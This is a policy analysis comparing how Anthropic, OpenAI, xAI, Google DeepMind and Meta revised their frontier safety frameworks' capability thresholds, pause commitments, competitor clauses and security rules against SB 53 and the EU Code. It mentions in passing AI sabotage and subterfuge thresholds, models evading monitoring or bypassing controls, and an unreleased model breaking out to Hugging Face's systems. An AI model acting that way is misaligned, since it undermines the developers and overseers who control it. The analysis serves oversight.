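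OpenAI's tiers for CBRN weapons contain no scores, although OpenAI writes that they "quantify" capabilities. The only figure is the baseline year of 2021. The fixed date is valuable because a baseline of the best tools currently available would rise with every new release, and a series of small increases might then never count as meaningful.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs tests with "pre-determined" levels of performance that suggest the model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI then considers expert testing and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment". This is a sensible way to use imperfect tests, but OpenAI doesn't publish the levels, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed one after seeing a model's results.

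OpenAI sets out two precautions. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since users may find better ways to draw them out. It also says it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it doesn't promise to do so every time.

OpenAI's Astra model has since met the Critical threshold for cyber, and therefore also the matching Tier 3, the highest cyber tier in the FGF. The Code requires an unreached tier, which OpenAI now lacks for cyber unless it has defined a higher one in its confidential framework for the AI Office.

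### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more often than any of its other thresholds. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two levels. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

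To define that acceleration, Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024. It estimated that more efficient algorithms were worth a further 2.8 times a year, and improvements made after training about 3 times. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 35 times a year in "effective" computing power, or roughly 1,000 times over two years (35 × 35). A model would reach AI R&D-5 if that two-year growth took place, or seemed set to take place, in one year. The factor of 3 was only an informal estimate, so the total is less precise than it looks.

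Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single AI research threshold, which a model crosses if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund point out that this is the old AI R&D-5 threshold in simpler words. Anthropic removed the level below it. A model that could do all the work of a junior researcher but didn't double the pace of progress would have crossed the lower threshold in 2025, but wouldn't cross the one in version 3.0.

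On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced on the page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold. A critic could conclude that it did so just as its models were about to reach that limit.

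Anthropic's defenders can reply that the old threshold had stopped working well. There is no agreed test for whether a model can replace a junior researcher. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for each model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 that same day.

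The sabotage threshold in version 3.0 also covers part of the risk that AI R&D-4 addressed. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was "autonomous internal sabotage" by a model. The new threshold requires only a "moderate" capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so a model might reach it before it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore probably kept an early threshold for sabotage but lost the one for automation itself. Anthropic acknowledged in version 3.0 that it "may be sensible to add earlier" thresholds, but had not added any by version 3.4.

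Two later revisions changed the remaining threshold again:

| Version | A model reaches the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed significantly |

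Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* clarified, after questions from readers, that "two years in one" meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. The difference is large because researchers who get twice as much done may not make discoveries twice as fast. The revision also strengthened the policy slightly, since a model could now reach the threshold by replacing the research staff even if progress didn't double.

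However, version 3.1 also made the threshold harder to check. Outsiders can estimate how fast AI advanced from 2018 to 2024, but nobody can observe how fast it would advance today without help from AI. Anthropic has to estimate that pace, and a high estimate makes the threshold harder to reach.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the July change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Suppose that effective computing power grew 16-fold a year at its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and that it still does, but would now grow only 4-fold a year without AI tools. Under version 3.1, this counts as AI doubling the rate of progress, because one year with the tools produces as much growth as two years without them (4 × 4 = 16). Under version 3.4, growth would also have to reach 256-fold a year, equal to two years of growth at the earlier fastest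 pace (16 × 16).

Anthropic made this change deliberately. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and that progress might well stay steady if AI tools only offset a slowdown. In the same revision, it required that even greater acceleration "seems likely" to follow from the trend, where before it was enough that the trend "could lead" to it. Both edits raise the threshold. The reasoning is coherent, but in the example AI would already be responsible for much of the progress, and a company that depended so heavily on AI systems for research would have good reason to check their work closely. Anthropic would have to rely on the staff-replacement test or the sabotage threshold to catch such a case.

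According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, the FCF lists the same threshold as Tier 2 in the category "Sabotage and Loss of Control". There is presumably also a lower tier, which could serve as the early warning that the RSP now lacks for automation. If California's Attorney General argued that Anthropic had ignored Tier 2, the case could depend on an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

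### Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's lower threshold for weapons also became narrower, though it changed less. Version 2.2 covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons. Version 3.0 drops nuclear and radiological weapons, and covers only chemical and biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, not as SB 53 defines the term. If "catastrophic damages" has a similar meaning, a model that helped a novice make a weapon that could kill several hundred people might not reach the threshold.

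In version 2.2, Anthropic had also explained how to judge this kind of help. Testers were to compare what a would-be attacker could do with the model to what they could do with only the online resources of 2023, assuming funding and up to a year of work. This fixed baseline served the same purpose as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools.

The higher threshold went through three definitions in just over a year:

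| Version | Who the model helps | How much help | How severe the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | State programmes with moderate resources | Lets a team with the skills of new PhD biologists approximate a world-class weapons team | Not specified |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | "Significantly" helps | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
| 3.3, May 2026, kept in 3.4 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Replaces a specialist of whom there are perhaps hundreds in the world | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |

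The May 2026 revision lowered one part of the threshold and raised another. A weapon no longer has to be far worse than a pandemic that killed millions, so more weapons qualify. But the model now has to "functionally substitute" for a rare expert through the whole process of designing and using the weapon, which is a stricter requirement than significant help. A model that cut a team's work from five years to two, but left the team still needing the expert, could have met the February definition but would not meet the May one.

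Whether this made the threshold stricter overall depends on which condition a model meets first. The May definition is easier to apply because testers can give a team of recent PhDs access to the model and see whether the team can complete the steps that normally require a leading specialist. With "significantly help", testers have to decide how much help is significant. Anthropic also revised this threshold in the FCF.

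### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind removed the numbers from its critical capability levels in September 2025, nine months before xAI dropped its limits. In version 2.0 of its framework, a model reached the level for assisting cyberattacks if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more". In version 3.0, its help must be enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". For AI research, version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration from historical rates.

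Google DeepMind described these edits as sharpening, and in one sense they are, because the new definitions concern the harm itself. A threefold cut in the cost of an attack might do more damage than a tenfold cut if defenders were less prepared for it. But expected harm is an estimate that combines the model's abilities, the number of attackers and the strength of defences, so two careful teams could disagree widely about it. They would be more likely to agree on what an attack cost with and without the model. The new level for manipulation uses the same phrase about expected harm, so it has the same weakness.

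Meta's first framework already defined its levels by outcomes. A model was at the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" an attacker to carry out one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios, and at the high level if it gave "significant uplift" without fully enabling one. Because of the word "uniquely", a critical model would no longer meet the definition if another company released an equally dangerous one, even though its own capabilities had not changed. OpenAI avoids this problem by using a fixed baseline from 2021.

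Meta's April 2026 replacement framework still has a high-risk level, but reaching it no longer rules out release. Comparing only the two frameworks' definitions would miss this important change.

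## Rules for stopping or going ahead

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer has to decide whether to keep training it and whether to release it. Signatories to the Code agree to develop a model further, put it on the market or use it only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding on a release or on extensive internal use, but it doesn't set conditions for going ahead.

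The Code's wording is therefore stricter, although each company writes its own test of what is acceptable. In the year after the Code came out, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that had been in its voluntary policy, while xAI and OpenAI published new rules against going ahead when risks are unacceptable.

### Anthropic's pause commitment before 2026

Before 2026, Anthropic presented its RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that kept the risks acceptable. As Williams and Freund explain, the policy matched each capability level with a set of safeguards. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached that level.

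The policy also had an escape clause, which Anthropic widened over time. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post by thezvi that criticizes the rewrite, quotes wording that also required the other developer's actions to "pose a serious risk to the world". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

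The pause commitment was thus always conditional. But the default was to stop, and Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception openly.

### What RSP 3.0 put in its place

In RSP 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

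The gap between what Anthropic recommends to developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for models that could automate AI research. It recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use it to cause a catastrophe, including the company's own chief executive and hackers backed by leading states. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models for signs of bad intent, and publish the results. It could do all of this and still lack a strong argument that the model was safe, and the new policy would let it continue.

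The gap is smaller for chemical and biological weapons. With its ASL-3 protections in place, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for models that could help novices with these weapons, but does not guarantee this.

An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
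| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |

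Neither promise to delay applies if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says this is the situation it is worried about, and it is probably the most likely one, since several companies are close to the lead. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a terrorist group design a new pathogen would not trigger either delay unless it also crossed that threshold.

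In exchange, Anthropic offered two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If Anthropic uses that small added risk to justify going ahead when the industry-wide risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

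The other document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments". It will report whether it meets them, and will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to give readers an explanation but doesn't have to delay anything.

The text of Anthropic's framework no longer includes a general promise to pause, and it now lists the more demanding safeguards as recommendations. But it strengthens Anthropic's duty to explain itself. Williams and Freund write that no other leading AI company gives a structured account of its reasons for proceeding.

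### Anthropic's reasons and the reaction

Anthropic's main argument was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company paused while others carried on, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

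Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also gave practical reasons, which Williams and Freund summarise. One was that the old policy created an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that nobody can currently achieve the highest level of security against theft of model weights.

The argument about competitors rests on two predictions: that others would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that Anthropic does more good by staying at the front than by stopping. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real but say the argument leaves out a benefit of pausing. Because a pause would hurt Anthropic's own interests, it would be a credible signal of danger and might push governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if Anthropic said in it that the risk was unacceptably high but defended the release anyway.

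Much of the criticism concerned trust. thezvi argued that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made it harder to trust the company and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. thezvi's post quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". It also quotes Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

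These critics did not all want Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but still thought a company should answer for breaking a promise. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had a model that would have forced a pause.

Anthropic's defenders pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions. Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move. Sam Bowman, also of Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by 2026.

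The defence is correct about the text, but it makes any pause commitment of this kind worth less, because a company is most tempted to withdraw such a promise just before it would have to keep it. SB 53 would not have prevented the withdrawal, even if the RSP had been Anthropic's legal framework, because the law lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic's new policy is also hard to reconcile with its promise at the Seoul summit to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds.

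Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", but they became more positive on closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, so they thought less was lost by dropping the promise to do so. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and later used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they preferred the last. They still criticise Anthropic for making few firm promises in return. It could have guaranteed a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

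That verdict depends heavily on the prediction that Anthropic would never have paused. If there was even a modest chance that it would have paused for a dangerous model, the public lost more than Williams and Freund suggest.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4, and the compliance framework

Anthropic softened the change slightly in version 3.1 by adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, even in situations that the appendix doesn't cover. Anthropic described this as mostly a clarification. It is hard to see how the company could break this promise, since it only has to consider pausing.

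Another edit loosened the internal check on Risk Reports. In version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" had to comment on each report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from people closer to the work.

In July 2026, Anthropic raised its threshold for automated AI research. Its promises to delay apply only to models past that threshold, so they will probably take effect later than they would have before the change. Anthropic did not mention this effect in its changelog.

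None of these versions restored the general pause commitment, but Anthropic may still have a similar obligation in Europe. As a signatory of the Code, it has agreed to proceed only if it finds a model's systemic risks acceptable. The RSP leaves legal requirements that go beyond it to "separate documents", mainly the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF). The FCF's changelog lists revised tiers, thresholds and terms but no change to any rule on when to proceed, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have made its February change there.

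Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the EU Code of Practice could conflict. Suppose that Anthropic judged a new model to be highly dangerous, but no more so than models its competitors had already released. Under the RSP, it could go ahead if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, approved the Risk Report. Under the Code, it would have to determine that the model's risks were acceptable. It could try to write its criteria to count only the risk the model added to that from existing models, but it would have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

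### New stopping rules at xAI and OpenAI

In 2025, xAI wrote that it would weigh "various factors" alongside its two numerical limits when deciding whether to release a model. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed with a model's development, marketing or use only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. This commitment is taken almost word for word from the Code. If the risks are too high, xAI may restrict features to trusted users, add controls or repeat the assessment.

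xAI's new promise is stronger than the old one, which balanced different factors and so could have allowed the release of a dangerous model if the commercial benefits were large enough. The new promise also covers training and internal use. But it is far less definite than the numerical limits that xAI deleted in the same revision. A model that answered 10% of restricted biology questions would have failed the old limit of 5%, whereas xAI can now decide for itself whether that rate is acceptable.

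OpenAI's compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework (FGF), contains a similar rule for deployment. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. OpenAI also writes that a model with acceptable risks "may be approved for continued development". This implies that other models may not be approved, but OpenAI never promises to stop developing them.

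OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy, says that once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The FGF does not require a halt at its matching top tiers. OpenAI's clearest commitment to pause is therefore in the document that California will probably find harder to enforce.

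| Document | What the company promises not to do | What lifts the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.4 | Develop or deploy a "highly capable" model, in two situations that depend on competitors | A strong argument that risk is contained, or the loss of its lead; in the other situation, safeguards that match competitors' | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
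| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Deploy a High model; keep developing a Critical one | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk; for further development of a Critical model, specified safeguards and security controls | OpenAI's leadership, advised by a safety group |
| OpenAI's FGF | Deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Further safeguards | As in the Preparedness Framework |
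| xAI's June 2026 framework | Develop, market or use a model with unacceptable risks | A finding that the risks are acceptable | Not stated |

### Who decides what is acceptable

At OpenAI, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to deploy. The company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They need approval from the board and the trust only when competitors' conduct is a major part of the case for going ahead. At both companies, the final decision usually belongs to executives who are also responsible for commercial success. xAI does not name anyone to make this decision.

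The tests are also loose, since OpenAI and xAI both rely on an overall judgement of the evidence. None of the three companies publishes a level of remaining risk at which it would stop, such as a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe. Regulators set limits like this for some other dangerous technologies. Such limits would be hard to apply to AI, because nobody has good data on how often a given capability leads to disaster, and a precise limit could encourage a company to choose an estimate that falls below it.

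In the FGF, OpenAI makes one useful promise about its reasoning, which is to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". For example, if OpenAI wrote that its justification depended on users being unable to bypass a filter, it would have to reconsider that justification once a method of bypassing the filter was widely shared. How useful the promise is depends on how specific the conditions are, and OpenAI doesn't commit in the FGF to publishing them in full.

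### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind makes release depend on a safety case, a documented argument that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. In September 2025 it announced that it would also review safety cases before large-scale internal use of models that had reached its thresholds for AI research. This strengthened the policy, because such a model could dangerously speed up the company's own work without being released. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind judges for itself whether its case is adequate.

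Under its first framework, Meta would stop developing a model that reached critical risk and would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had brought the risk down to moderate. The April 2026 replacement changed the measure for high-risk models to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta's new measure is clearly weaker than its old rule. The old rule required Meta to hold a model back until the risk was moderate, while the new measure, as worded in Meta's change log, sets no level that the safeguards must achieve. Both lead to the release of a protected model if the safeguards work well, but they differ if the safeguards only partly work. Meta also hasn't signed the Code, so it hasn't accepted the Code's rule on unacceptable risk.

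### If a competitor goes first

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may lower its safeguards for a type of risk if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and find that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

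Fortune (2025) reported that, under the clause, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. In its own announcement, OpenAI referred only to a rival's "high-risk system", although the clause also covers Critical models.

OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old escape clause, which didn't require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other developer. They prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least protective developer, but they still allow safeguards to weaken gradually. If one company had almost no safeguards, OpenAI could cut its own substantially and still be more protective.

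Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. It could conclude that a weaker safeguard was enough because a similar model was already available elsewhere. OpenAI might not regard that as lowering its requirements, and then it wouldn't have to announce anything.

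The FGF omits the competitor clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework was probably the document California could enforce from January to May 2026, but it is now only a voluntary policy. The FGF's rule against deploying models with unacceptable risks has no exception for a rival's conduct, so OpenAI could use the clause exactly as written and still violate the FGF. The omission strengthens OpenAI's legal commitment only modestly, because the company also decides what counts as acceptable. xAI's June framework has no competitor clause either.

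### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was an early test of whether outsiders could hold a company to such a rule. The complaint concerned safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend). The group said the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

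The disagreement comes from the layout of a table. For each capability level, OpenAI describes the risk in one column and lists the required safeguards in the next. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, it includes safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning how independently the model can work. It does mention autonomy in the risk column, where it warns that models able to bypass its controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine its handling of every other risk.

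OpenAI argued that the phrase in the risk column limits the requirement beside it. This reading is possible, because safeguards exist to address risks, and the passage on autonomy is the only part of that entry about a model acting against its developer. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a safeguards report on misalignment as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model with High capabilities.

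The plain wording still supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put other conditions in the requirements column, such as "before external deployment", so it could have put autonomy there too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. The framework also lists a "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its protection against a misaligned model is adequate. That suggests OpenAI should have argued lack of autonomy with evidence in a safeguards report, instead of treating it as a reason to skip the safeguards.

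Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It used proxy tests and, in its reply to Nolan, also cited the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI later wrote in the FGF that it has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it, but it did not do so for autonomy in February.

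The Midas Project's case has a weakness too. The requirement in the table applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, but the complaint, as Nolan reports it, was about the launch. A court might want to know how widely OpenAI's own staff were using the model, and outsiders can't easily find that out.

Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since the law mostly requires companies to follow a plan they choose themselves. But the dispute also gives companies a reason to choose vaguer plans. The group could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had written down a specific safeguard for a specific capability.

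The FGF omits both the requirement and the disputed phrase. It lists no safeguards for its cyber tiers, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate" mitigations for each model. The FGF now places the ability to evade monitoring under loss of control rather than cybersecurity. OpenAI thus removed the ambiguity from its compliance framework by leaving out the commitment, which remains in the Preparedness Framework.

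### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

Six months later, OpenAI faced its stricter rule for Critical models. On 7 August, it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and that it was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model improves through trial and error. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A significant number of other Astra tasks stayed paused while engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

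Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face breach both gave OpenAI reason to slow down. OpenAI did not mention the instruction to halt when it announced the pause, and some Astra training continued under the new security controls. Compliance with the Preparedness Framework depended on whether those controls were safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard", which the framework had never defined. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still planning that update when it announced the pause.

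The episode is still evidence that at least one leading developer would stop while its competitors carried on, but it is weak evidence about a longer pause. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that by 1 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra broadly, with its most powerful cyber tools limited to a group of testers. A company can absorb a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the open-ended pause that Anthropic had once promised.

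OpenAI also introduced a narrower stopping rule that is more precise than anything in the FGF. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had treated uncertain evidence about a model's autonomy as a reason to go ahead.

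## Security, outside review and incident reporting

Safety frameworks include clauses on security, outside review and incidents, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all rewritten theirs. Security matters because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone if someone steals its weights, and outside review matters because outsiders have little reason to trust a company's test results if nobody independent has checked them. SB 53 requires developers only to describe their approach to security and outside review, while the Code sets minimum duties. Both also impose duties concerning incidents that apply whatever a company writes in its framework.

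### Security against theft

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft by people inside or outside the company, but the law doesn't set a required level of protection. Signatories of the Code must define a "Security Goal", stating which kinds of attacker their security should stop, and take measures that meet it. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outsiders and any other attackers the company expects.

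Companies often measure security on a five-level scale from a 2024 RAND report. A company at Security Level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. At Level 4, it can probably stop most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations, which are mainly state agencies.

Anthropic's RSP 2.2 included a security standard, ASL-3, meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets at once. ASL-3 did not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. A higher standard, ASL-4, would cover them, but Anthropic had not yet specified what it would involve. RSP 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

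In RSP 3.0, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The standard for protecting against state-level theft, security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", now appears only in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says developers would probably need this level of security for models that can automate AI research or help expert teams create new biological weapons.

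Anthropic's own plan for models that can automate research includes what it calls "moonshot" security projects. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched these projects and set more detailed goals for them. But research projects alone don't prevent theft, and in most situations the new policy would let Anthropic train a model that could automate AI research while foreign intelligence services could still steal it.

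In RSP 3.0, Anthropic also dropped two commitments about what it would do if its security was inadequate. Under RSP 2.2, if it couldn't meet the ASL-3 standard or find an equivalent stopgap, it would delete the model's weights and would pause training of any model with similar or greater abilities until the standard was in place.

The description of ASL-3 security is also shorter. The old text covered access controls, monitoring, suppliers and independent testing, and Anthropic expected to need 5–10% of its employees for security and related work. The new text refers to "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as robust and to publish updates in its Risk Reports. Readers can check whether the protections remain as robust only if those reports describe the controls in more detail than the policy does.

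Anthropic had already narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a model. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but RSP 2.2 excluded every insider who has access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request it. Anthropic explains in the changelog that people seeking help with weapons are more likely to get past a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. This is a reasonable estimate of how often theft might happen, but the excluded employees are the ones best placed to steal the weights. Both SB 53 and the Code include insiders, so Anthropic has to address them in its compliance framework, the FCF, which it describes as covering the protection of model weights.

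xAI's clause on theft became broader but less definite. In its February 2025 draft, xAI intended to have security "sufficient to prevent Grok from being stolen by a motivated non-state actor". By August, xAI (2025) claimed to have security of that standard. In June 2026, xAI replaced the claim with a promise to maintain a documented Security Goal and review it at least once a year. The goal names insiders, sophisticated non-state actors and state-sponsored actors.

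xAI goes slightly beyond the Code by naming state-sponsored actors, whereas the Code mentions only other attackers that a company expects. However, the August sentence was a claim about results, so the theft of Grok's weights by a criminal gang would have been strong evidence that it was false. The June sentence describes what xAI's security is "designed to protect against", so such a theft could occur without xAI having broken its promise. xAI also hasn't published the Security Goal itself.

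xAI did add two standards that an auditor can check. It bases its security on NIST 800-171, a set of US government requirements, and supports it with SOC 2 Type II evaluations, in which an outside auditor examines how well a company's controls worked over a period of months. But NIST wrote 800-171 for contractors that hold sensitive, unclassified government information. It publishes a supplement, 800-172, for organisations that face persistent and well-resourced attackers. xAI doesn't cite the supplement, although its Security Goal names attackers of that kind.

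Of the three, OpenAI publishes the most detailed list of controls. The FGF groups them under four headings that closely match the Code's: protecting unreleased weights, hardening access to them, insider threats, and security assurance. OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit, logs access in detail, and lists approval by more than one person among its access controls. It also screens staff and has both employees and outsiders test its defences.

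The FGF doesn't identify the attackers that these controls should stop. OpenAI may name them in its confidential framework for the AI Office, but the public can't tell whether the company is trying to keep out criminals or foreign governments. The FGF also lists the same controls for all risk tiers, whereas the Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for more capable models.

One control in the FGF is that OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox, an isolated environment, "with restricted egress by default", meaning that their access to outside networks is normally limited. The words "by default" allow exceptions, so OpenAI could have deliberately loosened the restriction for the test in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems and still have complied with the clause's wording.

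Google DeepMind had presented high security as an industry-wide recommendation a year before Anthropic did. In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, it matched its capability levels to RAND security levels, with Level 4 for models that could automate AI research. It recommended these levels for the whole field, arguing that one company's security does society little good if others leave equally capable models exposed. After Anthropic's change in 2026, two leading developers were treating protection against state-level theft as something the industry should do together.

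### Outside testers and reviewers

The Code requires signatories to have independent, qualified outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties, and to disclose with each new model how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the disclosure duty by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

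| Text | What outsiders do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | Evaluate models | Required, with two exceptions |
| SB 53 | Whatever the developer chooses | Describe and disclose |
| xAI, February 2025 | Attack Grok's safeguards to test them | "will subject" |
| xAI, August 2025 | Help identify steps in building weapons; receive unredacted documents | "works with"; "may" |
| xAI, June 2026 | No specific role in testing | None |
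| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Evaluate models and test safeguards | A promise, if OpenAI judges it warranted and feasible |
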